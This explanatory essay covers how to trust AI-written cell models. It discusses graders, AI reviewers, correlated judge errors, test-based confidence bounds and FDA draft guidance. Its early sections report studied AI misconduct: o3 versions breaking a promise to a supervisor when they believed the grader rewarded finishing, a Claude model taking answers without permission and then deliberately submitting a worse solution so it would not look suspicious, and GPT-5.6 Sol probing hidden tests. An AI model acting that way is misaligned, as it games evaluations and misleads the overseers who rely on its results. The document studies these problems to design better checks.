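An agent may also tailor its work to pass a check that nobody has shown it. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A language model can score well by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader rewards. These two strategies look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

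Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences.

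Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding task that it could complete by breaking the promise. Copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

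The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more on average, though on some sets the increase was small or uncertain. Højmark and colleagues found that none of the other explanations they considered, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, accounted for the results. But all the versions came from an older model that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, and the tasks had nothing to do with biology.

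An agent building a cell model may work hardest on what it expects someone to check. If it expects a knockout test, it may get growth right but be careless about protein half-lives. It may also hide how it passed. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

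### AI critics

Since people can't read every model, developers often have a second agent review the work of the first. *MechAInistic*, for example, pairs an "architect" agent with a "reviewer". In one case, it compared genome-scale models of immune cells from healthy people and people with rheumatoid arthritis, and proposed the experimental drug devimistat, which acts on an enzyme in energy metabolism. In another, on multiple sclerosis, it proposed the approved drug ivosidenib.

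Two plausible drugs do not show how much the reviewer contributed. Developers can measure that with an ablation study, removing one component and comparing the results, as Gottweis and colleagues did with the agents in Co-Scientist. Co-Scientist's reviewer first discards clearly flawed hypotheses without consulting sources, then reviews the rest with a literature search. This saves effort, but the first stage could discard a correct hypothesis that sounds wrong.

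In their audit, Luo and colleagues measured how much access to code and logs helps an AI critic. They gave a language model 200 research projects for each of four faults, half of them with the fault. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it read only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of every run. For selection after the fact, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%, which makes sense because a paper doesn't list the runs its author left out.

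Even with the logs, the critic caught 78% of faulty projects overall and flagged 30% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, it would flag about 78 of those and 270 sound ones, so a person would have about 348 to check. The researchers had planted some of the faults. The critic was a small model from 2025, so a newer one might do better.

### Debate, smaller claims and second versions

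In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole model if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one point that a laboratory can measure, such as how fast the drug-slowed enzyme described earlier works when it has plenty of substrate. But a debate exposes only errors that one side notices and has a reason to raise. If both systems wrongly assume that the drug acts on the enzyme, neither will tell the judge that it might act on a transporter instead.

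A reviewer can also split a long explanation into claims that a person can judge one at a time. In *Towards Autonomous Mechanistic Reasoning in Virtual Cells*, Jang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write explanations of cell behaviour as linked steps that can be checked. In the agent's account of embryo implantation, for example, an expert on adhesion proteins could judge the claim about which proteins stick together without knowing about the later steps. But the chance of an error grows with each step. If ten steps are each independently 95% likely to be right, the whole explanation has only about a 60% chance of being right.

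Checking the parts separately can also miss an error in how they relate. In the motor that created energy, every part was permitted. A reader might have accepted 1.158 and 0.614 as reasonable values for two separate constants, but the two values should have been equal.

A third option is to have a second AI system write the model again from the same description and compare the results. If they disagree, at least one version is wrong or the description is ambiguous. Agreement is less informative, because both systems can make the same mistake. On one device in the Modelica study, a sled on a spring, eight runs with language models from four companies got the mass wrong by between 2.47% and 2.64%. Two of these runs agreed to four significant figures, although one language model was almost 60 times the size of the other.

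The agents received the force on the sled as a list of values at regular intervals. All eight drew straight lines between the values, which turned sudden steps into ramps and made the force arrive slightly late. A wrong mass partly compensated for the delay. Anyone who took agreement between agents from different companies as confirmation would have accepted that mass.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

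Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in a model. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 90% of what the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If they always miss the same errors, they still miss 10%.

Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. If each reviewer misses a share p of the errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

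p² + ρ p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 29 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 |

The two middle values are measured average correlations between the mistakes of AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found 0.21 among ten judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 among nine. The judges were not reviewing cell models, so the correlation for that task could be higher or lower.

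A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the nine to about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

A unanimous verdict can be wrong much more often than it seems. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges labelled something a contradiction when it was not.

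Choosing better judges or judges from different companies may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accurate models tend to make the same errors, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge and found that both made many of the same mistakes. The cause might be similar training, overly literal reading or unclear instructions, but the data could not show which.

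In biology, AI reviewers can make the same mistakes because they learned from the same textbooks. Ten reviewers that had learned the N-end rule would probably all approve the wrong half-lives that Macklin and colleagues corrected. After one AI review, a conservation check or a new measurement is more useful than a review by another language model, because it doesn't depend on the same literature.

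### Hidden tests, reruns and new experiments

An agent that can take a hidden test repeatedly can work out the answers. Even if it learns only its total score on 100 secret mutants, it can change one prediction at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and know every answer after 101 submissions. An agent may also try to get at the test directly. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Both problems are smaller if the agent submits only once and its files run where they can't reach the answers, as with the hidden criteria in Morpheus.AI.

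Rerunning a submitted model without its author, as in Morpheus.AI, also catches honest mistakes. In the Modelica study, one agent reported parameters within a tenth of a percent of the true values, but its file still contained the starting guesses. When the researchers ran the file, the error was 750 times the noise. The mistake was probably accidental, because the agents fitted their parameters outside the file and had to copy the results back.

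New experiments are the best protection against memorised or leaked answers, but they have to measure different quantities from the old ones. The motor model that created energy also passed five new experiments, because they again measured only current and speed. Measuring the battery's voltage would have exposed the error, because the model's value was too low by a factor of about 1.87.

Changing the device is a stricter test than changing what drives it. Frochte and Schmidt increased one property, such as a mass or the stiffness of a spring, by half and made the same change in the models that had passed. For two of the devices, all 39 models still predicted the behaviour within the threshold. For the sled, whose friction the original data had not fully determined, only 6 of 19 did, though most of the others missed narrowly. Equations fitted to the data without physical parts had no mass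 or spring to change, so they were wrong by a factor of about a hundred or more. The biological equivalent is to alter the cell itself, for example by removing a gene, instead of altering only its food.

### Rewarding reviewers for finding errors

A reviewer rewarded for approving cell models has little incentive to look for faults. If it is rewarded for each error it reports, it can raise its reward by flagging everything. The reward has to depend on confirmed errors, with a penalty for false alarms. If another language model confirms the errors, the reviewer may learn to be persuasive instead of right, the same weakness Højmark and colleagues measured.

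Planting known errors in a model can show how many a reviewer misses. If the reviewer finds 45 of 50, it misses about 10% of errors like those. Real errors may be harder to find, because people tend to plant mistakes they can think of.

Comparing two reviewers' findings also gives an estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one finds 60 real errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. If they work independently, the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first one found it. The second found 40 of the first reviewer's 60, or two-thirds, so its 50 errors should be about two-thirds of the total. The estimated total is therefore 75, and since the two have found 70 between them, about five remain. But if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low.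 If the model actually contained 100 errors, for example, independent reviewers with these success rates would share only about 30. With 40 shared, 30 errors would remain instead of the estimated five.

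## Relying on a model without understanding it

Some errors will remain after any number of reviews, and no one can trace every step behind a large model's prediction to look for those errors. Philosophers disagree about whether a scientist can still be justified in relying on such a model.

### Humphreys on opacity

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every element that matters for judging its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know them all.

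Opacity therefore depends on the person. An engineer who knows how a computer's adding circuit works can accept its output without tracing the current through it. But prior knowledge only helps up to a point. A program that updated 10,000 equations for every simulated second of a 44-minute cell cycle would make 26.4 million updates. A person checking one update per second would need about 306 days without sleep to check a single simulated cell.

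Durán and Formanek distinguish two obstacles to checking a computation. A person may have no access to the steps, because the computer discards them as it goes, or may have access but too little time to check them all. Saving every step to disk would remove only the first obstacle.

If a belief is justified only when someone has checked the steps behind it, nobody is justified in believing what a whole-cell model predicts. The philosopher Julian Newman replies that such opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and that programs with well-designed modules need not be opaque. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides the details of one part of a program from people working on another. The *E. coli* whole-cell model gives a further reason to doubt Newman's solution. It has clear modules, yet a wrong number in the part that breaks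 down proteins showed up as a shortage of membrane.

### The reply from reliability

Durán and Formanek drop the requirement that anyone check the steps. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes another good cup tomorrow more likely, while a good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Similarly, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable.

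Goldman's theory doesn't require people to have any evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this, and they also expect scientists to be able to defend the methods that supplied the evidence. For example, if a simulation starts from a random arrangement of people in a city and its random number generator is faulty, the results are untrustworthy however good the rest of the simulation is. Each check may rest on another, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends.

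They list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own. Agreement between models is more persuasive when the models differ in structure. Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of regions linked by travel, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the regional one infected 5% to 10% more of the population. Agreement between AI-written models may be weaker evidence than their number suggests, since different language models can make the same mistake, as they did with the sled's mass.

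The obvious evidence for a model that nobody can read is its track record. Durán and Formanek concede that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. Critics of reliabilism can add that a track record covers only conditions like those already tested, while someone who understands a mechanism can sometimes foresee where it will fail. For example, a biologist who knows that flux balance analysis ignores regulation could have foreseen that it might wrongly predict growth on sorbitol, but one who knew only that its predictions for other sugars were all correct would have had no warning.

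Understanding can also mislead. The accepted N-end rule for protein half-lives was wrong about all six proteins that Macklin and colleagues chose to measure. The objection therefore shows that a user needs to know what the tests cover, not that a readable model is safer than a well-tested one.

### How much a perfect record proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of the cases its user will meet. The user picks n of these cases at random and tests the model on them. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time satisfies

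(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call p the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row only 4.9% of the time, so 300 passes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. They don't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on how reliable the model seemed before the tests. If the model failed one of the 300 tests, the results would be equally strong evidence only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

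Nobody has to understand the model to use this calculation, but it requires many tests. Sanghvi and colleagues measured three enzyme speeds to test the *M. genitalium* model, and Macklin and colleagues measured six half-lives. Even if all of these counted as passes and the researchers had chosen the proteins at random, the first model could still get 63% of such predictions wrong, and the second 39%. The bound understates the strength of this evidence in one way, because a correct prediction that overturns an accepted rule counts the same as one that anybody could have guessed.

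The bound also applies only to the average failure rate. A model that fails 1% of the time could fail occasionally on every kind of case, or every time on one kind that makes up 1% of cases.

### When the bound does not hold

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use. If a share s of future cases is of a kind that nobody has tested, the model could fail on all of them. After 300 passes on the familiar kind, the bound on the overall failure rate is then

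(1 − s) × 1% + s.

If 10% of future cases are new, this comes to 10.9%, and further tests on familiar cases can never bring it below 10%.

After debris struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003, NASA relied on a model outside the range in which it had been tested. *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* (Tatka, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers applied the existing model far beyond its intended use and wrongly concluded that the damage to the heat shield would not affect the shuttle's return. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members.

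Tests may also depend on one another. For example, an *E. coli* model's errors about three serine genes all came from a single reaction. Suppose 300 mutants fall into 30 groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Applying the formula for correlated judges from the previous section to each group gives the equivalent of about 55 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 5.5%. If every group passes or fails as a whole, there are 30 independent tests and the bound is about 10%.

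A track record also applies only to one version of a model or generator. Suppose a laboratory tests 300 models from one AI system, once each, and all of them pass. The results are evidence about that system. If the developer then replaces the underlying language model, the laboratory has no track record for the new system. The replacement may well be better on average, as newer language models were at rebuilding published models, but it could still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly.

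The same applies when an agent edits a cell model after testing. A program can rerun the old tests in minutes, but the tests are weaker evidence if the agent saw their results before editing.

Selecting from many models weakens the bound, even if none of them is edited. If an agent writes 1,000 models that each fail 2% of the time, about two of them will pass all 300 tests by luck.

### Weather forecasts and cell models

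People already make serious decisions using weather models that no one can follow step by step. *A forecast for large-scale, predictive biology* (Covert, Gillies and colleagues, 2021) compares these weather models with models of cells. A weather model may solve its equations at half a billion points for each time step. Forecasters produce a global forecast every day, and computers score it against the observed weather. As the forecasts became consistently accurate, people began to act on them, for example by evacuating before Hurricane Sandy.

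Scoring a weather model every day is useful because it shows forecasters how often its forecasts are wrong. A daily forecast for one city provides 365 results a year, although two rainy days in a row may come from the same storm and so count as less than two independent tests. Even this record includes few once-in-a-decade storms.

Results for biological models usually come more slowly. Covert and colleagues cite a model of HIV in human populations that predicted the spread of drug resistance. The data to check it took about two years to emerge. At one result every two years, 300 results would take 600 years. Cell models' predictions about growth can be checked faster, because one flask of barcoded mutants provides thousands of results. Tests of enzyme speeds or of a drug's effect in patients are much slower. Covert and colleagues wrote in 2021 that large cell models had not yet fully moved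 from making predictions to informing decisions.

Trust in weather forecasting also rests partly on understanding. Nobody follows the half a billion calculations, but physicists understand the equations for moving air, heat and pressure, and have good reason to expect them to hold in a storm unlike any on record. Cell modellers have no shared set of equations like this. They choose among descriptions that range from individual atoms to on-off switches, and a rule that works for a cell growing on glucose may fail when the food changes. A cell model therefore needs more testing in new conditions than a weather model, but generally gets less.

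### Standards that depend on the decision

Engineers have limited the cost of testing by asking for less evidence when a mistake would do less harm. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) took this approach in V&V 40, its verification and validation standard for computer models of medical devices.

Under V&V 40, modellers first state the question they want to answer and the model's context of use, meaning its exact role in answering that question. They then assess the risk of harm from a wrong result and set goals for the evidence before they start testing. Verification includes running the software on problems with known solutions and estimating errors from rounding or the size of the time step. Validation includes comparing the model with experiments and calculating how uncertainty in its inputs affects its predictions.

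According to Tatka and colleagues, V&V 40 has no scoring system that could separate credible models from the rest. NASA developed one after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. It scores a model from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including validation, the quality of the input data and the experience of the people involved. The overall score is the lowest of the eight, so a model with seven 4s and a 0 for validation scores 0, while an average would give it 3.5. MEMOTE averages its tests, so its overall score can hide a serious fault.

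Models of processes inside cells had no credibility standard, and Tatka and colleagues propose one. It would build on the field's shared file formats and automatic tests, and would ideally produce a score that modellers publish with each model. The need is clear from BioModels, whose curators could not at first reproduce 49% of the published models they reviewed, though with extra effort they reproduced a further 12%. Credibility also requires more than reproducibility. Tatka and colleagues point out that a model could meet every existing format standard and still predict negative concentrations.

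They acknowledge an unsolved difficulty in their proposal. A model's credibility depends on its context of use, so a program given only the model file cannot determine how much evidence is enough. The same score might be more than adequate for choosing an experiment but far too low for treating a patient.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adapted ideas from V&V 40 to AI models that support decisions about medicines. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the context of use, assesses the model's risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

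Risk combines two things. Influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be. FDA gives two hypothetical examples:

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | High | High | High |
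| It checks the fill level of every vial of a drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |

FDA expects a stricter standard of accuracy and more detail when the risk is higher. It recommends that companies test the model on data they did not use to develop it, report the uncertainty in its performance, and show that the test data resemble the conditions of use. It also recommends that they monitor models that stay in use and, depending on the size of a change, test them again. These recommendations address new conditions and changed models, but they do less to ensure that tests are independent of one another, since data the developer has not used before can still all come from one hospital.

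FDA recognises that it may be hard to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions. It asks companies to describe the model and how they built it, but not to show that a person can follow every step. In practice this is close to Durán and Formanek's position, and the evidence of reliability that FDA requires depends on the decision being made. When the evidence falls short, a company can test more, change the model, add safeguards, restrict its use, or add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model.

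FDA published this guidance as a non-binding draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version as of December 2026. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the agency's plans uncertain. In November 2026, FDA (2026) said that a key priority was a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI. Companies already use the draft. Tala Fakhouri, who helped write it and now works for the research contractor Parexel, told the reporter Brittany Trang that FDA meant it to be flexible but companies were interpreting it as conservatively as possible.

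### From choosing experiments to choosing a dose

Suppose an AI agent writes a model of a leukaemia cell, and the model predicts which compounds will stop the cell dividing. A laboratory has 1,000 compounds, of which 50 would work, but can test only 20. If it picks 20 at random, it will find one that works on average. If it tests 20 that the model suggests, and 30% of them work, it will find six.

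The model is wrong about 14 of the 20 compounds it suggests, but it is still worth using because the laboratory tests every compound to find out whether it works, and each mistake wastes one assay. The model may also have missed good compounds, which is a loss but harms no one. To justify using the model this way, the laboratory only needs to show that its suggestions succeed more often than random ones.

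A company then wants to give one of the compounds to patients, and asks the agent to extend the model so that it can choose the dose. The average concentration of the drug in the blood is

C = F × D / (CL × τ),

where F is the fraction of the dose that the body absorbs, D is the dose and τ is the time between doses. CL is the clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. Suppose the drug works above 1 milligram per litre and damages bone marrow above 3. The agent assumes that F is 0.5 and CL is 5 litres per hour, and recommends 480 milligrams once a day. This gives 0.5 × 480 / (5 × 24), or 2 milligrams per litre, in the middle of the safe range.

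In a patient with a damaged liver, clearance might be only 2 litres per hour. The same dose then gives a concentration of 5 milligrams per litre, which is dangerous. The model's laboratory successes, however many there are, provide no evidence about this because a dish of cells has no liver. To notice this gap, a person must know what a liver does but doesn't need to be able to follow the model's equations.

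FDA's draft treats the two uses differently. It excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to choosing compounds, but it covers AI models that predict drug concentrations and their effects in patients.

If the model alone set the dose, both its influence and the consequence of an error would be high. The company would need about 300 patients in a row without an overdose to show that the model overdoses fewer than 1% of patients, and about 3,000 to show that it overdoses fewer than one in 1,000. If 5% of future patients have damaged livers and the trial excludes such people, 300 patients without an overdose would show only that the model overdoses fewer than about 6% of future patients, since it could overdose everyone with a damaged liver. Each test also exposes a patient to the risk of an overdose.

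Relying less on the model is safer and needs fewer patients. A doctor could start everyone at 120 milligrams a day, which gives 0.5 milligrams per litre in a typical patient and 1.25 in the patient with the damaged liver. The doctor can then measure the concentration in each patient's blood and adjust the dose without knowing F or CL separately. If the concentration stays proportional to the dose, the typical patient needs 480 milligrams a day to reach 2 milligrams per litre, and the patient with the damaged liver needs 192.
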